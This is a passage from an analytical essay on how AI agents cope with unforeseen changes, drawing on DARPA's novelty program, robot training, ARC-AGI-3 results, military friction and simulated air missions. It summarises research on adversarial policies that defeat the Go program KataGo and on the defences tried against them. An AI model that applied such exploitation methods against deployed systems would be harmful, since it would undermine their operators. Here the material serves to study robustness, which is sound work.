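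The human detection rate is probably somewhat inflated too. The researchers asked the volunteers after every task whether they had noticed anything new, so they knew to look for it. With ten trials and only eight changes, each volunteer also met at least one change more than once, whereas the agents had to start each trial from the same initial state.

The next table shows the percentage of tasks passed late in a trial, averaged over the five scenarios. "Late" means the last two of the four changed tasks for people, and the last 20 of 40 for agents. "DQN" is a deep Q-network, the kind of learner that HYDRA outperformed in CartPole++. The adaptive version adds a component for rapid adaptation, and the fixed version stops learning after its initial training.

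| Change | People | Adaptive DQN | Fixed DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pig or block has a new colour | 95 | 79 | 65 |
| A fan blows objects to the right | 85 | 73 | 6 |
| A familiar updraught is stronger | 78 | 56 | 7 |
| Round wooden objects are magnetic | 69 | 75 | 10 |
| The slingshot is on the right | 97 | 0 | 0 |
| Gravity points upwards | 92 | 1 | 0 |
| The updraught pushes downwards | 78 | 45 | 7 |
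| A storm begins after the first bird | 76 | 21 | 27 |

The adaptive network recovered a lot of performance in five of the eight rows. A similar agent with a different kind of network did about as well. Both slightly outperformed people on the magnetic objects, but they had ten times as many changed tasks to learn from. Neither had reached the human level after four tasks.

The two failures at or near zero have a common cause. The game supplies a trajectory planner, which calculates where to release the bird to hit a chosen target under normal conditions. The agents kept using it when the slingshot was on the other side and when gravity pointed upwards. Their learning could change which shot they chose, but not how the planner calculated it. The agents were adaptive, but their builders had fixed this one component in advance, and it failed when its assumptions no longer held. People found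 these two changes among the easiest to adapt to, presumably because they could see at once that they had to aim differently.

People had the most trouble detecting the stronger updraught in the single-force scenario. They couldn't see it before they fired, and only had to adjust their aim slightly. They did equally well in that scenario whether or not they reported a change, which is consistent with the program's lesson that recovery does not depend directly on detection.

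Holder and colleagues said again in 2025 that people still did better on this test. The only agents compared with people were a random player, fairly small learning systems and agents with hand-written strategies, so the comparison does not show how large general-purpose models would do.

### The difficulty of measuring difficulty

In its 2019 call, the Defense Sciences Office set a goal of producing a theory of novelty with "quantitative measures corresponding to the difficulty imposed on AI systems". The program did not achieve this. Holder and colleagues conclude that there is no clear way to measure difficulty beforehand, because nobody has found a set of variables that determines it and because it depends heavily on the agent.

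*Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) separates complexity from difficulty. Complexity describes the space of possibilities in a domain, and difficulty is the challenge a particular novelty poses. The paper also divides complexity into an intrinsic part, which is independent of the agent, and an extrinsic part, which depends on the agent's skills. It proposes estimating a domain's complexity from its dimensionality, sparsity and diversity.

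Their examples show why these estimates don't translate directly into difficulty. Adding a boulder to a maze makes the environment more complex but makes the maze easier to solve if the boulder blocks a wrong path. Increasing the number of paths from two to ten makes the maze harder if only one leads to the exit, but not if they all do. A rock is a serious obstacle for a robot vacuum cleaner but not for a robot bulldozer.

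The program's teams also labelled novelties easy, medium or hard, but these labels did not always predict results. For example, the Monopoly agent described in the previous section won more games after a "hard" change of representation than after an "easy" one.

Scores from different domains or years are hard to compare without a scale of difficulty. If an agent's NRP rises from 0.75 to 0.85 between two evaluations with different novelties, the agent may have improved or the novelties may have been milder. The baseline agent's drop in performance partly corrects for this, because it shows how much a novelty harmed one ordinary agent. The safest comparison is between agents that faced the same novelties.

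Results from a simulation may also fail to hold outside it. Doctor and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle whose planning software came from a simulator, where every change the vehicle perceived corresponded to a real change in its situation. In the sea, sensor readings varied constantly even when nothing important had happened. Under these conditions, software built for the simulator tends to keep reporting discrepancies between its model and the world, and it can get stuck in a loop of replanning while the vehicle freezes or drifts off course. The vehicle could not carry out any non-trivial task until its developers simplified the sensor data sent to the planner. An agent that raises few false alarms in a simulated game could have the same trouble in a real setting.

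### Hidden in detail, anticipated in kind

The firewall hid the particular changes from the agent teams, but the teams knew the eight types of change to expect, and the 2019 call asked them to revise the list jointly with the evaluators. The agent teams would also need their own novelty generators for research, and the call encouraged them to share these. Applicants could state what information their agents would require, such as the type of a change or the fact that one had occurred, but the call asked them to keep this to a minimum.

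A team that expects novel events can give its agent a way to represent events. A good score may therefore show only that the agent can fill in details of categories its builders prepared. If so, the test has the same limitation as a robustness guarantee.

The strength of this objection depends on what the eight types leave out. If they covered every possible change, knowing them would not help a builder predict anything. They are broad, and a chess programmer who knows that "events" may change still has no reason to think of captured pieces that return after a delay. However, Doctor and colleagues say that such categories represent only the part of reality that is practically important and scientifically useful. The types also concern the world outside the agent, so damage to the agent's own sensors or computer does not obviously fit any of them.

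Builders could also learn from the format of the trials. They could assume that a normal period would come first, that a change would follow, and that the task would restart after each episode, so no single mistake could end the trial. In NovPhy, they could also assume that the change would last until the end of the trial and that there would be at most 40 normal tasks. An agent that always reported a change at task 41, without observing anything, would have a correct detection rate of 100 percent. If all lengths of the normal period were equally likely, its average delay would be 20.5 tasks. There is no sign that any agent did this. Real changes, by contrast, may come in the first minute, arrive several at a time, or disappear again.

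The program's strongest points are its firewall and its number of domains. The firewall matters because an agent can fail on hidden details even when it has all the concepts it needs, as the Minecraft agent did when it had to break a tap to get rubber. With several domains, a team also has to prepare for novel events in a way that works in different games, so it can't just list the likely events in one of them.

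Holder and colleagues, who are among the organizers, acknowledge that even in a simulation, "true open-world tasks are those we have not yet considered". A novelty generator written by a person can produce only the changes its program allows, even if the results are unpredictable. A test therefore can't sample from changes that neither the evaluators nor the builders can imagine, but it can measure how agents handle changes that only the evaluators thought of. This is still useful because many agents will meet people who know something their builders didn't.

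A stricter test could hide a whole type of novelty from the builders. Because SAIL-ON added types in stages, evaluators could in principle run agents from an early phase on types added later and compare their results with those on types the builders knew about. If the agents did much worse on the later types, that would suggest they rely on preparation for particular kinds of change. Similar results would be evidence that their methods carry over to new kinds, although the test would still cover only changes the evaluators had thought of.

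Holder and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the novelties and the schemes that generate them makes it difficult for peer reviewers to verify results, but they consider this secrecy essential for building open-world agents. For example, an outside reader of the Monopoly results cannot check which rule made the agent do so badly after the hard class changes, or whether a small correction would have prevented it, because the details were secret.

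NovPhy, by contrast, provides 350 tasks for each template, along with the program that generates them. Anyone can repeat the experiment, but the next team to build an agent can also practise on the same novelties. Evaluators could instead keep novelties secret until the tests are over and then publish them. Reviewers could then check the results, but the evaluators would have to invent new novelties for the next test.

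## Relying on broad training and varied methods instead of a list of hazards

The resilient agents in DARPA's program kept up their performance after a change even though they had no model of it, raised no alarm and made no repair. Builders can aim for this by training one agent under a very wide range of conditions, or by giving it several methods that fail in different situations. When this protects an agent from changes nobody thought of, it is evidence against the claim that agents are protected only against what their designers anticipated.

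### Domain randomization

A robot that learns by trial and error needs far more practice than a real machine could survive, so engineers usually train it in a simulator. Every simulator is slightly wrong about quantities such as friction and weight. With domain randomization, the builder does not look for the right values. The simulator draws new values from a set of ranges for each practice run, and the training algorithm looks for the policy with the best average result:

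max over π of [ average over λ of R(π, λ) ]

Here λ is the list of values for one run, and R(π, λ) is the reward of policy π in a world with those values. A robust planner would use the worst case over λ instead of the average. A policy with memory can also use the start of each run to infer which world it is in.

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes how a five-fingered robot hand was trained in this way at OpenAI. Engineers normally choose the ranges, but here a program set them. Training started in a single simulated world with values measured on the real robot. The program then repeatedly set one quantity to the edge of its range and tested the policy there. It widened the range if performance was above one threshold and narrowed it if performance was below another.

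The researchers first compared policies on a simpler task, turning a block to one target position after another. A trial ended after 50 successes, or earlier if the hand dropped the block or ran out of time.

| How the ranges were chosen | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| By engineers | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| By the program, equal training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
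| By the program, much longer training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The policy trained with the engineers' ranges did well in the simulated test because the test used those same ranges, but it almost completely failed on the real hand. With equal training time, the program's ranges were on average at least 1.6 times as wide, based on the paper's entropy figures, and the policy trained with them achieved about five times as many successes on the real hand. Each average for the real hand comes from only ten trials.

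To solve a fully scrambled Rubik's cube, a robot hand had to make 43 successful moves in a row. The best policy, after the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice, did this in two of ten trials and got at least halfway in six. In those trials, sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces. When cameras measured the angles instead, the hand got halfway in two trials and never finished.

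The researchers then disturbed the hand in ways that its training had not included. They put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand still completed several moves under each condition. OpenAI called the system "surprisingly robust", but the researchers did not measure how much its performance dropped.

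Akkaya and colleagues measured the effect of mid-run changes in 10,000 simulated trials. After the tenth and thirtieth flips of the cube, they either redrew all the physical quantities or locked a random joint. The failure rate jumped after each change and then fell as the policy adjusted, which the policy with memory in the toy case never did. However, a hand whose joint locked during the run never performed quite as well as one that had the fault from the start. They suggest that the policy may have "locked in" some of what it had learned, or may have had less time to learn about the fault.

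### Walking on ground the simulator could not produce

Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, trained a controller that lets ANYmal, a four-legged robot, walk without cameras, sensing only its joints and the motion of its body. Simulators of the time could not reproduce mud or snow well, so the robot practised only on simulated rigid ground, such as hills and steps.

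The training had two stages. First, a teacher policy learned with information only a simulator can provide, such as the exact shape of the ground around each foot. Then a student policy learned to imitate the teacher using only the recent history of the robot's sensor readings. In both stages, a program chose terrain the robot could cross in roughly 50 to 90 percent of attempts.

Without further tuning, the real robot walked through mud, snow, thick vegetation and running water. In mud it averaged 0.34 metres per second, compared with 0.20 for an established controller, which also often failed on such ground. At a DARPA competition in underground environments, the new controller ran two robots through four 60-minute missions without a failure. With a 10-kilogram load, almost 23 percent of its weight, the robot could still climb steps of up to 13.4 centimetres, although the researchers had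 never simulated such a load. The established controller couldn't climb any steps with it.

A likely reason is that mud affects the robot through quantities its training had already varied. The robot senses mud only as a foot that sinks, sticks or slips, and in simulation it had met slippery ground, sideways pushes and steps that trapped its feet. It learned to lift a trapped foot up to 22.5 centimetres instead of 12.9, although nobody had specified this reflex. The same movement helps when a branch catches the foot. A similar but much smaller overlap helped the cautious vehicle avoid displaced obstacles. Training on a few kinds of rigid ground prepared the robot for a wide range of natural environments that its builders could not have simulated.

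The overlap has limits. Lee and colleagues say that the robot will walk off a cliff if somebody commands it to. It cannot detect a cliff in advance from its joints, so it would need a new sensor, and more practice on rigid hills would not help.

Later controllers have extended these results. *GRoQ-LoCO* (2025) describes one that handled smooth and rough slopes of up to 40 degrees on four robots, although its training data contained no slopes. *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (2026) reports that a robot could use a three-legged gait it had never practised, even while climbing stairs at high speed.

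*LoComposition* (2026) shows that the controller with better results in simulation can be the more fragile one. It compares two controllers for the same robot, one of which also learned to save energy. The other mastered harder terrain in simulation but failed all five attempts at a real course with platforms and a ramp. Adding a 20-millisecond control delay in simulation raised its speed error from 0.17 to 0.47, but raised the energy-saving controller's only from 0.19 to 0.26.

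Broad training can also leave gaps even when the rules never change. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned from millions of games against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent specifically to find KataGo's weaknesses, and it won more than 97 percent of their games. In the best-known version of the attack, KataGo builds a ring-shaped group of stones and fails to defend it from capture. KataGo's self-play had rarely led to such positions. Holder and colleagues cite this attack as an example of open-world novelty, although every position in it follows from the ordinary rules.

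### Portfolio methods

An agent can also keep several methods for the same task and try another when one fails. Dietterich included this among his approaches to unknown unknowns and quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who said that people "usually know several different ways to do something".

His main example is SATzilla, a program for satisfiability problems, which involve deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. For example, "(A or B) and (not A or C)" is true when A and C are true. Real problems can have thousands of variables, and a solver that is fast on one may be hopeless on another.

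SATzilla first runs one solver for 5 seconds, which solves 40 to 45 percent of problems. It then runs a second, different solver for 2 seconds, which solves another 5 to 14 percent. If neither succeeds, it computes 48 features of the problem, such as the ratio of clauses to variables, and a trained classifier picks one of seven solvers to run for the remaining time. On a set of 1,490 problems with a limit of 1,200 seconds each, SATzilla solved 92 percent. The best single solver in the comparison solved 80 percent, and choosing the best solver for every problem would have solved them all.

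A portfolio does not need a model of its own uncertainty, because running a method shows whether it works. Suppose one solver succeeds on 80 percent of problems and another on 50 percent. If their failures are independent, trying both solves 1 − 0.2 × 0.5, or 90 percent, even if nobody knows these figures or understands why either solver fails. But if the second solver fails on every problem that defeats the first, it adds nothing. The builder therefore has to choose methods with different weaknesses, which is easier than predicting every hard problem. SATzilla's classifier depends more on prediction, since it was trained on past problems and may choose a poor solver for a new kind of problem.

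Satisfiability is a favourable case because a failed attempt uses only computing time and a solver can check its own solutions. It puts the values into the formula and confirms that every clause is true. Dietterich points out that combinations of machine-learning models cannot check their answers this way. If two image classifiers disagree about a photograph, the system has to estimate which one is right.

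The convoy's choice of road falls between these cases. Suppose the demolished bridge is 3 hours down the long road. If the convoy is allowed to turn back and take the short road, it arrives after 10 hours, or 18 on a slow day, instead of 30. The planner needs only a second road and a rule for when to turn back, and doesn't have to list missing bridges as a hazard. The convoy can easily see that it cannot cross. However, it loses 6 hours on the failed attempt, and if the enemy attacks at the bridge, it may not get a second attempt.

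Dietterich also proposed "knowledge-level portfolios", in which a system understands the same thing in several ways. A program can recognize an arch by its structure, as two upright blocks with a third on top, or by its use, because a child who pushes a toy car through an arch has to change hands. An unusual arch might fail the first test but pass the second.

### What an agent must learn to survive many changes

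Broad training may sometimes work because it forces the agent to learn how its world works. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a result of this kind in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They describe the world as a causal network, in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has a table of its probabilities given its causes. The agent observes some of the variables, makes a decision and receives a utility.

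A shift is an intervention on the network, such as forcing a variable to a certain value, perhaps only with some probability. The agent's regret under a shift is:

regret = best possible expected utility under the shift − the agent's expected utility

Suppose the agent's regret is at most δ under every shift in a large set, which contains all probabilistic mixtures of such interventions. The agent's decisions are then enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the variables that affect its utility. For small δ, the model's error is at most proportional to δ, and when the regret is zero the model is exact. The theorem holds for almost all networks in which different shifts call for different decisions and the agent's decision does not alter the other variables that determine its utility.

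A coin toss illustrates the idea behind the proof. An agent wins a dollar for correctly calling a toss, and the coin lands heads with probability 0.6. Under the shift, somebody turns the coin to tails with probability q. The probability of heads is then 0.6 × (1 − q), so the best call changes from heads to tails at q = 1/6. An observer who sees the agent switch there can calculate that the original probability was 0.5/(1 − 1/6), or 0.6. If the agent is allowed up to 2 cents of regret, it may switch slightly early or late, and the observer's estimate will fall between 0.588 and 0.612.

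Shifts also reveal which variables are causes. Suppose rain floods the convoy's long road and also leaves mud on returning trucks. A planner can normally predict a flood from muddy trucks. If somebody starts washing the trucks, they will be clean whether or not the road is flooded. To do well before and after this change, the planner has to treat the mud as an effect of rain rather than a cause of floods.

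The theorem covers changes to variables in the network. This network is the researchers' description of the world, so the agent's builders need not have listed the variables. An unlisted cause may also be covered if it has the same effect as an intervention on a listed variable. For example, a potato in the tailpipe has much the same effect as forcing the variable "engine starts" to "no". But an intervention can only set a variable to one of its possible values. If the longest travel time in the network is 12 hours, none of the shifts the theorem covers can produce a 30-hour trip. Low regret under all these shifts therefore implies nothing about how the agent would handle a 30-hour trip.

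The proof also gives the agent a separate policy for each shift without specifying how the agent finds out which shift has occurred. Identifying the shift may be most of the difficulty in practice. The theorem also assumes an agent that already has low regret, so it does not show that broad training will produce one. Dietterich had made the similar point that causal models in general allow good predictions in new situations as long as the causal variables stay the same.

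### General-purpose models in unfamiliar games

Large general-purpose models have the broadest training of any current AI systems. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests them on turn-based games without instructions. The agent has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan its moves. Its score depends partly on how many actions it needs. People can solve all the games.

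When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50 percent, according to the April revision of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the benchmark. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the best score had reached 30.16 percent by July 24. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 percent on another.

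A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. With the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes, and every company's models run under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a large gain from the same two features for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

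The 62.7 percent is therefore the figure to compare with other models' results on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, had wrongly compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's Standard score of 7.8 percent. The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. Astra still scored 96.7 percent on the Provider Adapter with reasoning set to "none". Its lower score on the Standard harness was apparently due largely to poor memory of its earlier work, not an inability to understand a new game.

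Astra's methods resemble the repair loop of earlier agents. It wrote compact notes on objects, rules and plans in its own notation. In a separate setup that let it run code, it built a program to navigate a maze game, added rules for combat and moving guards, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what it observed. HYDRA's designers had to list the quantities it could adjust, but nobody gave Astra a list of rules for these games. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 percent of levels.

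These results are strong evidence that broad preparation can carry over to unfamiliar rules, though the evidence would be weaker if the builders had seen the games. On the public demonstration games, a harness with as much human knowledge built in as possible scored 95.3 percent, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. The main scores come from a semi-private set of games, but developers can still prepare for the general format, much as DARPA's teams could prepare for eight types of novelty.

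ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation as demands the games share with real-world tasks. But after Astra's result, ARC Prize stressed that the games are deterministic, have fixed goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

### Rules that change during a task

A player in a new game knows it has something to learn, and if the rules stay the same, everything it observes remains useful. But when the rules change without warning in the middle of a task, an agent that has been doing well has little reason to explore, and its earlier observations now support the wrong rule. A long record of success can also make the agent slower to adapt, as happened with the agent that averaged over all its records.

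In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists have used since the 1940s, a player sorts cards by colour, shape or number and learns only whether each choice was right. After a run of correct choices, the examiner changes the sorting rule without saying so. Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025) gave the test to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test*. The models matched or exceeded people when they received the cards as text and the prompt told them to reason step by step. Their results depended heavily on both conditions.

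The models in that study date from 2024 and are far weaker than Astra, so their failures under other conditions are weak evidence about current systems. Their successes are also limited evidence that models are ready for novelty. The test switches among only three simple rules, and it is famous enough to appear in the models' training text, so a model that recognizes it can already predict that the rule will change.

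A harder test could combine the two designs. Evaluators would let a model master several levels of an unfamiliar game, then change a rule without notice. A second copy, with no experience of the game, would play the same levels under the changed rule. If the first copy did worse, the difference would measure how much its earlier success had held it back. Similarly, the robot hand did worse when a joint locked during a run than when the joint had been locked from the start.

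## Judging how much friction these methods absorb in a conflict

Unlike the examiner in a card-sorting test, an opponent in a conflict wants the other side to fail. The opponent looks for changes that will make this happen, and can start with whatever the other side has left out of its model. According to RealClearWorld's *Reconsidering Clausewitz on Friction* (2023), the US Air Force strategist John Boyd objected that Clausewitz wanted to overcome friction on his own side but did not think of magnifying it for the enemy. A planner in a conflict therefore faces both ordinary accidents and difficulties that an opponent has created deliberately.

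### The case that friction persists

After the Cold War, some American officers and analysts predicted that sensors and computers would remove most friction from war. One policy study forecast that commanders would have information of "near-perfect clarity and accuracy". Barry Watts, a defence analyst, had flown fighters over North Vietnam and later worked on an official study of the air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War. In *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (2004), he argued that friction is a structural feature of combat, and that technology can shift the balance of friction between two sides but cannot eliminate it.

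He reworked Clausewitz's lists into eight sources of friction: danger, physical exertion, uncertain information, resistance within one's own forces, chance, physical and political limits on the use of force, the unpredictability of the enemy's reactions, and a mismatch between ends and means. An uncertainty set can represent some of the uncertain information and chance events. It does not address a mismatch between ends and means, because a robust planner takes its objective as given.

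His main historical evidence is the Gulf War. The American-led coalition had satellites, guided bombs and stealth aircraft, and it shot down 33 Iraqi aircraft and apparently lost one fighter in air combat. But low cloud spoiled more than half of the stealth strikes planned for the second and third nights. The coalition also failed to destroy Iraq's nuclear-weapons programme. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq had switched from plutonium, which requires large, visible reactors, to uranium, which it enriched by three methods at dispersed, hidden sites. Coalition planners had identified fewer than half of these sites by the last days of the war.

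Watts compares this campaign with Germany's defeat of France in 1940. Both winners acted much faster than their opponents could respond, and both let part of the enemy's army escape. About 338,000 Allied troops were evacuated from Dunkirk in 1940, while armoured units of Iraq's Republican Guard escaped in 1991 and threatened Kuwait again in 1994. Watts concludes that friction had probably not diminished much in half a century, but concedes that there is no common scale for measuring it.

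Since nobody can observe future wars, he also argues indirectly. American code-breakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages before the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, but the attack still came as a complete surprise because analysts could not separate relevant signals from irrelevant ones and misjudged the risks Japan would accept. Some information does not exist when a commander needs it. In February 1991, nobody could know whether the coalition had destroyed enough of the Republican Guard to protect Kuwait, because that depended on what Iraq later did with the rest. People also have physical limits. Coalition officers in 1991, like soldiers in the American Civil War, began to falter after about four days with little rest.

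The best numbers in his study come from air combat. In 112 engagements over Southeast Asia from 1971 to 1973, 81 percent of the crews who lost their aircraft either did not know they were under attack or noticed too late. Pilots from the Second World War had given similar estimates. In simulator trials that began in 1981, one side had a new medium-range, radar-guided missile. The better-equipped side did better overall, but situational awareness still influenced the results more than any other factor.

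These percentages show that surprise still caused most losses, but not that the amount of surprise stayed the same. An air force that loses 100 aircraft, 80 of them to unseen attackers, has the same percentage as one that loses 10, 8 of them to unseen attackers. Better information can also greatly change results. In *Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (2005), Gonzales, Hollywood and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, analysed exercises in which F-15 pilots shared a common picture over a data link. These pilots shot down about two and a half times as many opponents per loss as pilots who had only voice radio.

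The definition of friction is another weakness. If friction is everything that separates real war from war on paper, it will persist in any war, but that tells us little about how much trouble it will cause. Some of the argument also applies only to people, since a machine does not need sleep after four days. Watts himself limits his conclusion to wars in which human purposes and frailties play an integral part. *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War* (2024), an article in the US Naval War College's journal, argues that new technologies appear to reduce some kinds of friction but amplify others, and may add new ones. There is strong historical evidence that friction persists, but only weak evidence that it does so undiminished.

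### Novelty in simulated air missions

DARPA's program included a military domain, in which an AI agent controls a simulated fighter jet. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes a basic scenario in which the jet has to destroy an ammunition store while evading two missile launchers. When the missiles' range increases without notice, an ordinary agent flies within range and loses the jet. It does not recognize the change, so it keeps sending more aircraft, which are lost in the same way.

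Chadwick and colleagues give military examples for all eight types of novelty. A civilian town may stand near the target, a launcher may turn out to be a decoy, or a damaged sensor may send false data. For missile range, they propose easy, medium and hard versions, with average ranges of 50, 55 and 60 kilometres.

The agent scores 1 if it destroys the target without losing an aircraft. It scores 0 if it loses aircraft without destroying the target, or if it runs out of time. It scores 0.5 if it aborts without loss, which the researchers interpret as a sign that it detected the change and understood it well enough to justify turning back. But an agent that never took off would also score 0.5 every time without detecting anything, and an agent that always attacks would have to score 1 in more than half of its missions to beat that average. The scale has no score for a mission that destroys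 the target but loses an aircraft.

Chadwick and colleagues did not report scores for any agent. *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World* (Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2024) reported results for a version of HYDRA, the agent that had corrected the mass of a cart. HYDRA flew campaigns of 20 missions against an enemy radar station, with an unannounced change at a random point. The baseline was a copy of HYDRA that could not detect changes or repair its model, although an earlier passage describes it as the simulator's own default planner. The table gives percentages from the more realistic of two simulators, after the change.

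| Change | Targets destroyed: baseline | Targets destroyed: HYDRA | Aircraft surviving: baseline | Aircraft surviving: HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer missile range | 0 | 9 | 0 | 64 |
| Target survives more hits | 0 | 64 | 100 | 93 |
| Severe weather | 0 | 71 | 100 | 100 |

In another test, a protected site stood beside the target, and the right response was to abort. The baseline hit the protected site in every mission, while HYDRA hit it in 5 percent of missions.

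HYDRA clearly outperformed the baseline, but it performed poorly when the missile range increased. On the scoring scale above, it would have earned at most about 0.37 per mission after that change, less than an agent that stayed on the ground. In the simpler simulator, which had less random variation, it destroyed every target after the same change, but only half of its aircraft survived.

HYDRA also did worse than the baseline before two of the changes. It destroyed 78 percent of targets before the missile range increased and 83 percent before the target became tougher, while the baseline destroyed them all. The shortfalls of 22 and 17 points equal HYDRA's false-alarm rates in those tests. False alarms may have led HYDRA to alter a correct model, or missions that failed by chance may have set off the alarms. Chao and colleagues note that their planning model did not yet account for all of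 the simulator's ordinary randomness.

Some repairs succeeded even though they misidentified what had changed. When advanced enemy fighters appeared, HYDRA sometimes inferred that the missiles' range had increased, because either change could destroy its aircraft and leave the target standing. It then flew further from the missiles, which also happened to keep it away from the fighters. One repair can therefore work for several causes, as defenders of model repair claim, but an enemy who understood the mistake could move the fighters to the new route.

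The developers chose by hand what HYDRA could repair: the areas of bad weather and no-fly zones, protected sites near targets, missile ranges, and the number of hits a target could survive. These choices closely match the changes in the tests. HYDRA repaired its model only after a mission ended, so the repair could not save any aircraft lost in discovering the change. The changes were also random, so no opponent was looking for the ones HYDRA would handle worst.

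### What a searching opponent found in Go

Researchers have measured the effect of such an opponent in Go. Their trained adversary beat KataGo by exploiting its failure to handle ring-shaped groups of stones correctly. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that the attack could win even when KataGo looked further ahead, using ten million steps of search per move, and that one of the researchers learned to carry it out without a computer.

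In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences to see whether builders could close this gap once they knew about it. KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to the program's training. The researchers ran nine rounds in which an adversary found a new attack and KataGo then trained against it. They also built a program that used a vision transformer, in case KataGo's type of neural network had caused the weakness.

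Before these defences, the original adversary won 97 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 steps of search per move. After training on the attack positions, KataGo never lost to it. The program with the new type of network lost 2.5 percent of its games against that adversary at 512 steps. The researchers then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

| Defence | Defender's search steps per move | Games won by a new adversary |
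|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, network of December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions, network of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions, network of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91 percent came from a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones and a rule against repeated positions then prevents it from recapturing. All the other attacks in the table were variations on the ring-shaped group, and people can easily handle every one of them. The builders had therefore identified the danger and trained against many examples of it, but the program still did not learn the general lesson, which shows that identifying a hazard in advance does not guarantee protection against it.

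More search helped against some attacks. The adversary that won 81 percent of games at 512 search steps won only 4 percent at 4,096. But training that adversary had taken less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train the defender. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a fixed attack takes few resources, unlike defending against an opponent who keeps adapting. They suggest training against a much larger variety of attacks, or updating the defender while the adversary is still learning.

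The set-up favoured the attackers, who could play as often as they liked against a frozen copy of the defender. A military enemy can rarely do this, unless he captures the system or buys the same one. But Go has fixed rules and no hidden information, so the defender never encountered an outcome that was missing from its model. An enemy in war has far more kinds of gap to look for. The tests cover networks only up to May 2024, and later versions may resist these attacks better.

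### Slack and its limits

Slack can protect a plan against an attack that the planner did not predict. If the convoy has 24 spare hours, it can take the 30-hour detour around the demolished bridge instead of the usual 6-hour trip and still arrive on time, even if its planner never thought about bridges. The same hours would cover delays from a flood or a navigation error. This is a strong objection to the claim that plans protect only against what their designers anticipated.

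However, a reserve absorbs losses only up to its size, and builders often choose that size based on the hazards they know. For example, the 8-hour reserve on the earlier supply route was based on delays already in the model and would not have covered the detour.

The reserve must also be of the right kind, since extra time does not replace burnt trucks. In the Gulf War, the coalition flew more than 68,000 armed sorties, compared with fewer than 1,000 by Iraq, so it could absorb the loss of many missions to cloud. But the extra sorties could not help against nuclear sites it did not know about.

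Slack also has a drawback even when nothing goes wrong. In *On War*, Clausewitz describes a reserve as a way to prolong a fight or meet unforeseen threats, but he criticizes commanders who keep troops out of a decisive battle.

An opponent can make a reserve much less useful. Suppose a convoy planner can hold full reserves against only two of three kinds of loss: time, fuel and trucks. If accidents affect each kind equally often, the reserves cover two thirds of them. But an opponent who discovers that the convoy has no spare trucks will attack the trucks every time, and the reserves will cover nothing. If, before each mission, the planner instead secretly chooses at random which reserve to leave out, the opponent has to guess, and the reserves again cover two thirds of the attacks. Even then, the opponent may strike repeatedly until a reserve runs out, destroy the reserve itself, or find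 a fourth kind of loss.

### Questioning assumptions and noticing small failures

Assumption-based planning helps planners decide where they need slack. Dewar, Builder and colleagues at RAND developed it for the US Army and described it in *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993). It starts from an existing plan and has five steps:

1. List the assumptions on which the plan depends.
2. Identify the load-bearing assumptions, whose failure would force a major change of plan, and find out which of them are vulnerable to plausible events.
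3. Choose signposts, or warning signs that an assumption is failing.
4. Choose shaping actions, which help an assumption to hold.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

For the convoy, one load-bearing assumption is that trucks can cross the river on the long road. A lack of oncoming traffic might be a signpost. Guarding the bridge would be a shaping action, and carrying bridging equipment would be a hedging action. The planner doesn't have to predict why the crossing might fail, because the same preparations may help after a demolition, a flood or an accident.

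The 1941 attack on the Philippines shows why signposts matter. American commanders there heard about Pearl Harbor nine to ten hours before Japanese aircraft arrived. Watts recounts that they reacted slowly because they believed that Japan's large carriers were busy elsewhere and that its fighters could not reach them from Formosa. Only the belief about the fighters was wrong. A planner who had marked the fighters' range as a vulnerable assumption might have used the warning better, though this is easy to say in hindsight.

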